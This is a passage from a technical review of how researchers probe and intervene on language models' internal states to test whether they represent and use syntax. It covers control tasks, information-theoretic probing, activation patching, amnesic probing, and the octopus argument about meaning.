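To turn distances into a tree, a program links the closest pair, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. Here it links *cats* to *bark*, *dogs* to *near* and *near* to *cats*, which connects all four words. The true tree has the last two of these links but joins *bark* to *dogs*. The attachment score is the share of true links that the program recovers, ignoring their direction:

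attachment score = 2 / 3 = 67 per cent

Anyone could draw a tree that joins each word to the next, without using a model. Hewitt and Manning found that this tree scores 48.9 per cent on the newspaper sentences of the Penn Treebank. They compared it with probes on BERT and on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018.

| What the probe reads | Links recovered |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, before any context | 26.8% |
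| Nothing (each word joined to the next) | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, passed through a recurrent network with random weights | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first layer with context | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The network with random weights has learned nothing about sentences, but it scores 59.8 per cent because it mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours. Only the remaining 22.7 points of BERT-large's score are evidence of what it learned in training. They are good evidence, because a linear map has little capacity to work out a parse by itself. The map also reached the full score with only 64 to 128 dimensions, although BERT-large's vectors have 1,024.

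Hewitt and Manning describe this as evidence that the vectors contain entire syntax trees. That goes somewhat beyond what a score of 82.5 per cent supports. If errors were independent, the probe would get only about 3 per cent of 20-word sentences completely right. The probe recovers an approximate tree, which may still be accurate where it matters. In a demonstration with only four sentences, Hewitt put more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe kept the subject and verb close together in the tree, even though it made mistakes no parser would make, such as attaching *the* to a verb.

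### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe could learn a lot of grammar from its own training sentences, as the parser did with the RoBERTa trained on randomly drawn words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own.

They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. If *ran* drew tag 10, it had tag 10 in every sentence, whatever its role. ELMo can't have learned these tags, since Hewitt and Liang had just made them up, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. For parse trees, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

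selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech, neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Tree links, bilinear (the simplest probe for pairs of words) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
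| Tree links, neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The neural network with 1,000 units predicts parts of speech no better than the linear probe but memorises nonsense much better. For tree links, it learns the nonsense slightly better than the grammar. Its extra 3.3 points over the bilinear probe could therefore come from its own learning. Dropout, the usual way to keep a probe from memorising, didn't reliably help the neural networks, though it raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7.

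Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe predicts parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 versus 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity is lower on the first layer (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe memorises more easily from the first layer because words are easier to identify there.

Selectivity doesn't measure how much of a score comes from the network. A probe that could memorise tags hasn't necessarily done so, so the linear probe's 97.2 per cent can't be divided into 26 points from grammar and 71 from memory. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses a prompt to get the labels from the model. This method scored 74.5 per cent on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison,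 but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. If only the probe were responsible, it should learn those labels equally well from any network's states.

### The information-theoretic reply

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between finding structure and learning the task. They treat probing as an attempt to measure mutual information, which is how far knowing a vector R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

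I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before the vector is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Researchers can't compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe gives an upper limit on it, because an imperfect probe's predictions are more uncertain than they need to be. A better probe gives a closer estimate, so on this account researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build, however complex it is.

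Pimentel and colleagues point out an awkward consequence of their argument, which is that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, and we know this before training any probe. Computation can't add information about a sentence that the sentence didn't contain. BERT also almost certainly produces different vectors for any two different sentences, so in principle one could recover the words from the vectors, and no information is lost. A compressed computer file of the sentence also contains all of this information, but nobody would credit the file with knowing grammar.

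I read this proof as showing that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. BERT differs from a compressed file in how easily one can extract the syntax. Pimentel and colleagues accept that many researchers probably had ease of extraction in mind, and they urge the field to define it properly, though they don't attempt a definition.

They also measured how much BERT's vectors add to knowledge of the individual words. In eleven languages, they compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. For parts of speech, BERT was ahead in only five languages. In some of the others it seemed to contain less information than fastText, which is impossible in theory, so the estimates must have been inaccurate. For naming the relation between two linked words, such as subject or object, BERT was ahead in every language, but by at most 12 per cent.

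That last figure makes BERT's contribution look smaller than it is. In English, the uncertainty about the relation is 4.48 bits initially, 1.00 bit given the two words' fastText vectors, and 0.45 bits given BERT's. The difference of 0.55 bits is 12 per cent of the initial uncertainty but 55 per cent of the uncertainty that remains given fastText. The second percentage is more relevant, because context can reduce only the uncertainty that the words themselves don't resolve.

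Belinkov (2021) reviews the dispute in *Probing Classifiers* and reports that the two sides are closer than they appear. Zhu and Rudzicz later showed that selectivity and Pimentel's comparison with a simpler vector are almost equivalent, both in theory and in practice. Belinkov also describes how Voita and Titov tried to define ease of extraction by measuring how short a code is needed to transmit the labels to somebody who already has the vectors. Labels that are easier to learn from the vectors need a shorter code. He concludes that probes can't establish how well a network represents syntax in absolute terms, but can show that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another.

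Control tasks work best for properties of single words, and Belinkov thought it was unclear how to extend them beyond that. Researchers have since adapted them to other cases. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which isn't about syntax, assigns random labels to positions in a chain of reasoning to check that its probes detect more than a state's position in the chain.

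### Do probe scores predict grammatical behaviour?

If probes find the syntax that models use, then models with better probe scores should do better on tests of grammar. Ananth Agarwal, Jasper Jian and colleagues tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open models, from a 14-million-parameter version of ELECTRA to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on the Penn Treebank:

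- the structural probe
- a variant that rotates and stretches the whole vector instead of selecting part of it
- a "head word" probe, which picks the word that each word depends on, and so also recovers the direction of the link

For each model, they took the probe from the layer where it worked best, applied it to the acceptable sentences in BLiMP, and compared the probe's attachment score with the model's accuracy on the minimal pairs.

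A model with richer vectors might do better on both measures for reasons unrelated to syntax. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe, trained to predict how similar two words are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignores context. They used only pairs with the same part of speech, so that differences in grammatical category would not affect the similarities.

They then fitted a straight line to the 32 models:

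BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × attachment score

| Syntax probe | β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² | β₁ with the control probe included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 | 0.109 |
| Rotating variant | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 | 0.102 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 | −0.048 |

A coefficient of 0.133 means a model whose structural probe recovers 10 percentage points more of the links would score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The adjusted R² of 0.049 means probe scores account for about 5 per cent of the variation in BLiMP scores between models. If probe scores and BLiMP scores were unrelated, about 12 per cent of such studies would find a coefficient at least this far from zero.

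The results for BLiMP's 13 separate phenomena were no better. Subject-verb agreement is among the clearest examples of dependence on structure in English, but its coefficient for the structural probe was slightly negative (−0.108) and not significant. Only two of the 39 combinations of probe and phenomenon were significant after correction for the number of tests. Both were for anaphor agreement, as in *many girls insulted themselves*, where the structural probe had a coefficient of 0.165 (p = 0.019) and the rotating variant had one of 0.173 (p = 0.002).

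Agarwal and colleagues distrust this exception because the control probe also predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms (0.287, p = 0.009), although its training had nothing to do with grammar. An isolated correlation may therefore not show that syntax is responsible. This is a fair warning, but it is only indirect evidence about anaphors. The control probe didn't predict accuracy on anaphors (0.025), and including it left the structural probe's coefficient almost unchanged at 0.168. It is also not very surprising that a probe for knowledge of individual words predicts accuracy on irregular forms, which people have to learn word by word.

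The team also compared the structural probe's results with the model's preferences on single sentences. In *the prints of every vase aggravate Nina*, a model needs to connect *aggravate* with *prints*, so they checked whether the probe recovered that link and whether the model preferred *aggravate* to *aggravates*. They did this for two difficult sets on agreement and two on questions, where the important link joins a question word to its verb. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40 to 60 per cent of sentences for most models. Attachment scores for whole sentences hardly differed between the pairs that models got right and those they got wrong. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher attachment scores on the pairs they got right.

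### Three explanations for the mismatch

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing "does not at all predict" performance on targeted tests. The probes may miss the syntax that models use, BLiMP may not measure it, or the 32 models may have been too few and too alike to show a relationship.

The comparison between models is weak evidence for the first explanation, because it covers only 32 models. The published coefficient and p-value imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.30. The data are therefore compatible both with no relationship and with one in which 10 extra points on the probe go with 3 extra points on BLiMP. Many of the models are closely related, such as four sizes of GPT-2, so they provide less independent evidence than 32 unrelated models would. All are competent at English, and the paper notes that BLiMP scores don't vary enough for the head word probe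 to predict them. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of success among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall. When the range is wider, as with the RoBERTa models trained on shuffled text, parser scores and agreement scores tend to fall together, though not in proportion.

BLiMP's loopholes could also hide a relationship between the quality of a model's parse trees and its score. If models can pass the test without a parse tree, there is no reason to expect better trees to lead to better scores, even on the difficult agreement sets, where matching the verb to the first noun is enough.

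The single-sentence results avoid the problem of range because they compare sentences within one model. But a match of 40 to 60 per cent is less informative than it looks. If a probe recovers the link in 90 per cent of sentences and the model chooses the right verb in 50 per cent, the two must match on between 40 and 60 per cent of sentences, however closely they are related. To interpret the figure, one would have to compare it with the match expected by chance for each model.

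The probe also relies on a vector that plays no part in the model's choice of verb. It measures the distance between *prints* and *aggravate* using the vector that the network computes after reading *aggravate*. A next-word model has to assign the verb a probability before reading it, from its state at *vase*, so the verb's own vector can affect only later predictions. In BERT-like models, the tester hides the verb while measuring its probability, so that vector isn't available there either. A better test would check whether the state from which the model predicts the verb singles out *prints* as the subject.

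So the study shows that an attachment score is a poor basis for ranking competent models by their grammar, which was a common way to read such scores. It doesn't show that probes miss the syntax models use. The review by Graichen and colleagues has evidence similar to the study's, from a much larger body of work. Probing studies report success about equally often for every area of grammar, while accuracy on tests differs clearly between areas. If probes measured the knowledge behind a model's behaviour, they should find less of it where the model does badly.

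### Probing in 2026

Interest in probing fell after Belinkov's critique. Graichen and colleagues count 27 probing studies of BERT-like models in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Recent work has mostly moved away from a single score for the whole parse tree. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) scores the structural probe separately for each of the 42 types of link in its data. An average over all links could easily hide a failure on the few that a particular grammar test depends on.

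In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested whether a model and a probe on its internal states could identify who leaves in two kinds of sentence. In *John told Mary to leave*, it is Mary, but in *John promised Mary to leave*, it is John. A model that always picks the noun nearest to *leave* gets only the first right. On sentences like the second, a small instruction-trained Qwen3 model answered correctly 25 per cent of the time, while the best probe on its internal states was right 90 per cent of the time. Qwen3-14B, a much larger model, scored 58 per cent when choosing between paraphrases of such sentences, and its best probe scored 100 per cent. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the models represent who leaves but fail to use the information when they answer.

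The result is suggestive, but there is a possible simpler explanation. The paired sentences differ only in the main verb, so the states need only record whether that verb was *told* or *promised*. The probe could learn from its labelled examples that *promise* goes with the subject, which the model itself may not have learned. The test set is also small, with 48 items across English, Chinese and German, and the reported score is the best from many layers and combinations of vectors. Picking the best of so many scores could lift even a useless probe well above 50 per cent, though not to 100.

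Simpler probes leave less room for this kind of learning. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) averaged the states for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They classified each new sentence by which side of the midpoint its state fell on along that direction. This separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. A direction computed from one kind of error also worked for many other kinds, and to some extent in other languages. If a probe had only learned a rule about agreement from its examples, that rule would not help it detect errors with words like *ever*.

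Li and Kim required every probe to score at least five points higher than one trained on shuffled labels. They also found that related properties such as plausibility couldn't fully explain the direction. This is better evidence than a high attachment score that a model distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in general. It isn't evidence that the model represents a parse tree, because a model could detect an error in a sentence without representing how the rest of the sentence fits together.

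Researchers can also look for syntax without a trained probe, which rules out the possibility that the probe learned the task instead of the model. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied DeepSeek-V3, which is far larger than the models in most of this research. They averaged the states of sentences that share a structure but not a meaning, then subtracted this average from the state of another sentence with that structure. This made its state much less similar to those of other sentences with the same structure. Subtracting an average over sentences that share a meaning reduced similarity in meaning, and the two effects were partly separate.

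### What a probe result supports

A failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks syntax. Pimentel argues that the information is nearly always present in some form, so the failure shows only that this type of probe, with this much training, couldn't extract it from this layer. The failure is stronger evidence if the same probe succeeds elsewhere. The structural probe recovered 26.8 per cent of links from ELMo's context-free word vectors and 77.0 per cent from the next layer up, which is good evidence that ELMo combines words into something like a structure between those two layers.

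A successful probe is evidence that a model's states encode syntax if it clearly beats the same probe on an untrained network and can't do nearly as well on random labels. Probes of BERT pass the first check by more than 20 points. Showing that the model also uses this structure to produce its output takes other evidence. Belinkov, Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy trained models on data where a grammatical property such as tense never varied, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still recover the property from the models' states.

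## Changing internal states to see whether syntax is used

A probe can detect information that a network doesn't use to produce its answers. Similarly, a listener can estimate a car's speed from the sound of its engine, but muffling the engine won't slow the car down. To find out whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to change the internal states that carry it and check whether the answers change. Few of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed do this.

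### The steps of an intervention

1. Locate a candidate, meaning a part of the network whose state seems to carry the property. The property might be whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. Predict what changing that state should do. If the model uses the subject's number to choose the verb, turning singular into plural should make *are* more probable than *is*.
3. Make the change and see whether the prediction holds.
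4. Make a control change of equal size that has nothing to do with the property. Damage almost anywhere can lower a network's scores, so a drop means little unless the control causes a smaller one.
5. Check that unrelated behaviour stays the same. If the model also starts naming different objects, the change has affected more than number.

*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) shows why the control matters. Switching off neurons that seemed to handle syntax lowered accuracy on BLiMP by about 3 per cent, while switching off random neurons lowered it by less than 1 per cent. But in the hidden states, switching off the supposedly syntactic parts lowered accuracy no more than switching off random ones. Without the control, that drop would have looked like evidence that those parts handle syntax.

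### Subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. They used pairs of English sentence openings such as *the executive that embarrassed the manager* and *the executives that embarrassed the manager*, where the next word should be *has* after the first and *have* after the second.

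They located the candidate by activation patching, which means running the model on one sentence of a pair, replacing its state at a single point with the state from the other sentence, and letting the run continue. If a state from the singular sentence makes *has* more likely relative to *have*, that point carries the subject's number to the verb. Repeating this across layers and words traced a route through the network. In early layers, the information is at the subject noun. At layer 13, one attention head copies it to the last word before the verb, where it sets the value of a neuron in the same layer. Positive values promote *are* and *were*, and negative values promote *is*, *has* and *was*.

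Patching on similar Spanish sentences pointed to the same head. Ferrando and Costa-jussà then looked for the direction along which the head's outputs varied most in English, and found that it separated singular subjects from plural ones. If that direction stands for number in general, and not just for English number, it should also control Spanish verbs. They tested this by computing

new head output = old head output ± α × English number direction

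where α is a fixed amount that they chose on separate validation sentences. On average, adding the direction made the model favour a plural Spanish verb after a singular subject, and subtracting it made the model favour a singular verb after a plural subject.

The model's other predictions mostly stayed the same. In the one printed example, the ten most probable next words before the change include *era*, *es* and *fue*, all singular forms of "to be". After the change, the plurals *son* and *eran* replace them, while common words such as *de*, *en* and *se* remain. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B have a similar head, but in Gemma 2 2B steering fully reversed the preference only for plural subjects.

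Ferrando and Costa-jussà don't report a control with a random direction of the same length. The omission would be serious if they had only measured how much the change hurt performance, but a random direction is unlikely to turn *es* into *son* when added and *son* into *es* when subtracted. A bigger limitation is that the direction encodes grammatical number after the model has selected the noun that determines it. The subject is the first noun in these sentences, so the model could have found it without parsing the sentence. The experiment is strong evidence that Gemma uses grammatical number to choose verb forms, but weaker evidence that it identifies subjects by sentence structure.

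### Heads that track the subject

A component can look specialised for syntax and still have little influence. The smallest version of GPT-2 has four attention heads that consistently link a verb to its subject. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, forced these heads to attend only to the wrong noun, such as *bed* in *the flower by the bed is*. The model then had to choose between *blooming*, which suits the flower, and *made*, which suits the bed.

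On a scale where 1 is the model's preference when *flower* is the only noun and 0 is its preference when *bed* is, the average over 46 such sentences fell from 0.94 to 0.72. If the four heads had determined the model's preference, the average should have fallen below 0.5. The four heads had no significantly greater effect than four random ones when measured on pairs of words like *blooming* and *made*, but they did when measured on the model's predictions for its whole vocabulary.

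The failed intervention isn't evidence that GPT-2 ignores syntax, because the model still treated the flower as the subject afterward. Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may also reach the prediction by other routes. A failed intervention may therefore have changed only one of several copies of that information.

### Deleting a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from BERT's final states, including parts of speech and dependency labels (which name a word's role, such as subject or object). For each property, they trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then checked whether BERT could still predict words.

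In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment and added two removal methods that delete only one direction per label. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after each removal, followed by accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions. BERT scored 94.1 per cent before any removal.

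| Removal method | Dependency labels / random | Fine parts of speech / random | Coarse parts of speech / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes (Elazar and colleagues) | 7.1 / 12.3 | 12.3 / 56.5 | 61.9 / 89.7 |
| Repeated probes (2025 repetition) | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

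The large drop in the first row is weak evidence that BERT needs dependency labels, because removing them deleted 738 of the space's 768 dimensions. That would ruin almost any prediction. The random control did nearly as much damage, and in the 2025 repetition it did more. The two newer methods delete only 41 directions for dependency labels. Random deletions of that size barely matter, so the drop of 7 to 15 points is good evidence that BERT uses something closely tied to these labels.

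These figures come from tests in which the word BERT had to predict was visible in its input, so it may have needed little grammar to predict it. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in pretraining, accuracy fell from 57.0 to 4.7 per cent whether they deleted dependency directions or random ones. A dependency label also gives a word's grammatical role but not the word it attaches to, so the experiment tests whether BERT uses grammatical roles rather than a complete tree.

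Phrase boundaries gave the opposite result. A probe correctly predicted whether a word began a phrase 85.1 per cent of the time, compared with 59.3 per cent for always guessing the most common answer, yet deleting this information left word prediction accuracy at 94.2 per cent. BERT's final states therefore contain information about phrase boundaries that its word predictions don't need. When the word to be predicted was hidden, deleting this information from some middle layers lowered accuracy, so BERT may use it earlier and retain it afterwards without using it.

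### Exchanging one direction between sentences

Deleting a property can show that it matters, but exchanging its value allows a more specific prediction, because the output should change in a particular way. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) built 29 English tasks for this purpose in *CausalGym* and ran them on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one task, the base sentence begins *the author near the senators* and the source sentence begins *the authors near the senators*. Both are grammatical, but the base sentence should continue with *is* and the source sentence with *are*.

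The experimenters replace the base state's value along one direction with the source's value:

new state = b + ((s − b) · a) a

Here b and s are the base and source states, and a is a direction of length 1. For example, if b is (2, 5), s is (−1, 7) and a is (1, 0), the new state is (−1, 5), which has the source's first value and the base's second.

They measure the effect as

effect = log [ (p(is) / p(are)) before × (p(are) / p(is)) after ]

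If the model gives *is* four times the probability of *are* before the exchange, and *are* four times the probability of *is* afterwards, the effect is log 16, or about 2.8. The table gives results for the largest model, averaged over tasks and layers, using the most effective word position in each layer.

| How the direction was found | Effect | Effect after subtracting the control task |
|---|---|---|
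| At random | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between the two averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |

Changing a model's internal state along the direction found by a linear probe shifts the odds by a factor of about 30, while changing it along a random direction has almost no effect. So, at least for these simple contrasts, probes find information that the models use.

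Distributed alignment search has the largest effect because it trains the direction specifically to change the output. Arora and colleagues also tested it on a control task that replaced the correct next words with arbitrary ones, so that the search had to make the model output *dog* or *give*, for instance, instead of *he* or *she*. It could often do this, and subtracting its success on the control task removes its advantage over the probe. It even found effects in an untrained network. A large effect from this method is therefore weak evidence of syntax unless the same search fails on a suitable control.

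### Mechanisms shared across constructions and languages

A rule of grammar should apply to more than one kind of sentence. In *I wonder what the lion ate*, *what* is the object of *ate* but comes before it, leaving a gap after the verb. *It was the gazelle that the lion ate* has the same kind of gap, although it looks quite different. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tests whether Pythia models handle seven such constructions in the same way.

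Researchers used distributed alignment search to find a direction that makes the model expect a gap, training it on six constructions and testing it on a seventh. In sentences with one clause, the direction transferred significantly better to the new construction than to two control tasks, at every word position tested. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other contrasted verbs like *ran*, which can be followed by a full stop, with verbs like *liked*, which need an object such as *him*. Sentences with and without a gap differ in the same next words. This second control largely answers the worry about the search method, because a direction that merely pushed the model towards a full stop should have worked there too.

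The shared mechanism is less general than a textbook grammar rule. Transfer was weaker when the missing object changed from a person to a thing, even within one construction, although standard accounts of these sentences don't treat that difference as important. A direction learned on single-clause sentences also transferred only weakly to two-clause sentences. Boguraev and colleagues note that human grammar may be similarly fuzzy, so imperfect transfer doesn't by itself show that the models are unlike people.

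Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for representations of grammar shared across 23 languages in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few reusable features. For categories such as number, gender and tense, they trained a probe in each language and picked the 32 features that most influenced the probe. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

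Removing every feature shared by at least two languages cut the accuracy of the Llama probes to 61 per cent, which is near chance. This shows which features the probes rely on, but the model may rely on others. The translation experiment is better evidence that the models use these features, because Brinkmann and colleagues changed them directly and report precise changes in the models' output. But languages mostly mark these categories on individual words, so the result is only weak evidence of how a model groups words into phrases.

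### Three objections

An intervention may push a network into a state that no sentence would produce, so that its output reflects the disruption rather than its normal workings. Steering by a large amount is especially open to this objection. The best reply is to use values from real sentences. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) did this with a set of neurons that seemed to control agreement. Replacing the states of the surrounding neurons with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number left the preference for the correct verb almost unchanged (3.54, compared with 3.48 before). Using real values weakens the objection but does not remove it, because a state that combines values from two sentences may still be unnatural.

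Researchers can also limit the side effects of these changes. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a score that penalises any change in the output other than verb number. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) steers a model only where the model already gives enough probability to *is*, *are*, *was* or *were*. The paper studies agreement in six models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, and reports that this steering reverses agreement with little effect on other words.

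The second objection, that a mechanism for agreement is not a grammar, is true. But the filler-gap study found that some mechanisms cover more than one construction, and *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) extends this to agreement. Across seven models, switching off the 1 per cent of units that responded most to a BLiMP phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by 7.6 per cent on average, compared with 1.7 per cent for random units. The models kept most of their ability, so those units can't be the whole mechanism.

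*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) tests structure more directly by comparing grammars built from nested phrases with artificial ones that depend only on word position. For each type of grammar, switching off the neurons most important for it hurt performance more than switching off those most important for the other type. This difference would be unexpected if the model treated every sentence as a flat string of words.

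Existing work only partly answers the third objection, that most cases are simple and in English. The Spanish and 23-language results show that some mechanisms are not specific to English, but the separation between nested and linear grammars was less consistent in Japanese than in English and Italian. Nearly all the sentences come from short templates, because swapping internal states requires closely matched pairs of sentences. Nobody has shown that these mechanisms handle the long, irregular sentences found in ordinary text.

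### Do understanding tasks depend on syntax?

Very few researchers have changed a model's syntactic information and measured the effect on an understanding task. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) made the most direct attempt in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* They trained probes to extract parse trees from BERT's internal states, then gradually adjusted those states until a probe produced a different tree. For example, they could impose either reading of *the girl saw the boy with the telescope* and ask who had the telescope.

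When Tucker and colleagues changed the internal states of a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions so that they matched a particular syntax tree, the model shifted towards the answer that tree implied. An earlier study with ordinary probes had found no such effect. Tucker and colleagues traced this to redundancy in the model's word vectors. Either half of a vector carried almost as much information about the word's place in the tree as the whole vector did, so a probe could learn to read one copy while the model used another. They hid random parts of the vector while training their probes, so the probes had to use every copy. Changing the states to match the correct tree also improved the model's answers to difficult questions, such as what was green in *the person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green*.

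The result was different for inference, which was tested with one BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI and another on both MNLI and HANS. In one item, the models had to judge whether *the keys are green* follows from *the person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green*. Both models answered "entailment" to every item of this kind, and no imposed tree changed their probabilities by more than 1 per cent. Imposing the correct trees for 486 HANS pairs did not significantly change either model's accuracy.

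For the model trained only on MNLI, this fits its tendency to answer "entailment" whenever the words overlap. The evidence about the other model is weaker because that model already got 99 per cent of the HANS pairs right, so correct trees could hardly have improved its score. Wrong trees would have been a better test. The question-answering result also shows that a better probe can overturn a negative finding.

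Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) came closest to removing syntax from a larger model in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*. They picked out the 1 per cent of neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B whose values had the most unusual distribution, and set those neurons' negative values to zero. Scores on BLiMP and another collection of minimal pairs fell sharply, but average accuracy on eight tests of reasoning and comprehension, including BoolQ and WinoGrande, fell by only about 4 points.

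A control experiment did the same to the 40 per cent of neurons with the least unusual values, which harmed the model's general ability to predict text by a similar amount. This left grammar largely intact but lowered scores on the eight tests by about 11 points. Llama can therefore lose much of its preference for grammatical sentences and keep most of its score on these tests, as one would expect if few of the questions depend on that preference.

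But Kong and colleagues did not remove parse trees. The extra damage was to the prediction of punctuation and small words such as articles and auxiliaries, so the model may have become worse at predicting grammatical text while still working out who did what. The 4 points it lost could also have come mostly from questions that depend on sentence structure.

Experiments that add syntax to a model have been no more decisive than those that remove it. Kulmizev and Nivre describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to parse sentences before fine-tuning them on inference, paraphrase and commonsense tasks. The models became excellent parsers but improved little or not at all on the tasks. Either the tasks require little syntax, or the models already had enough of it before they were trained to parse.

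## Whether such results can show what a model understands

Llama kept most of its score on comprehension and reasoning tests after Kong and colleagues damaged its preference for grammatical sentences, so the scores mostly reflect something other than that preference. That could be understanding, though some researchers deny on principle that a model trained only on text can understand anything.

### The octopus argument

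Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning links form to what a speaker wants to communicate. They write it as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains each pair (e, i) in which people can use expression e to convey intent i. To understand e is to recover i. The listener starts from the expression's conventional meaning, which is the same on every occasion, but often has to go further. If someone says that a photographer asked them to "do a Napoleon", the listener must work out that this means a pose with one hand inside the coat.

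Intents concern things outside language, such as windows or bank accounts. A model trained only to predict text is given expressions but never the intents behind them, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn how the two are related.

Bender and Koller's best-known illustration has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk well. But when A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how B got on with it, the octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know what *coconut* or *rope* refers to. It sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote after similar messages, and A may well be satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who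 has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus fails here. When they gave GPT-2 a similar question, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

So they don't claim that a model without understanding could pass every test. They predict that a sufficiently sensitive test would expose it.

### Replies to the octopus

Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language*, instead favours a theory on which a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. The octopus could learn that coconuts are hard, grow on trees and are heavier than eggs, and these relations would already be part of the meaning of *coconut*. He also compares text to a shadow of thought. Mathematicians have shown that it is sometimes possible to recover the full shape of a changing system from a record of only part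 of it, so a good enough learner might recover some of the thought behind the text.

Even with a complete map of these relations, the octopus couldn't work out which object on the beach is a coconut. Piantadosi cites evidence that a few labelled examples can be enough to connect a model's map of word meanings to the world, at least in simple domains. The objection still partly holds, since somebody has to supply the examples. But the evidence suggests that what the octopus lacks may be small compared with what it has learned.

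A second weakness is how the argument separates form from everything else. In another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, a model reads all the Java code on the website GitHub and then has to run a program. They argue that it couldn't, because it has seen no program's inputs and outputs. They accept, however, that the code includes unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a particular input, and that a learner could get some meaning from these if its developer had equipped it to recognise them. Ordinary text contains something similar when a story gives a problem and its solution, such as driving off a bear with a sharpened stick. It isn't clear why a developer would have to point out such passages, since a model predicts text better if it learns what follows from what.

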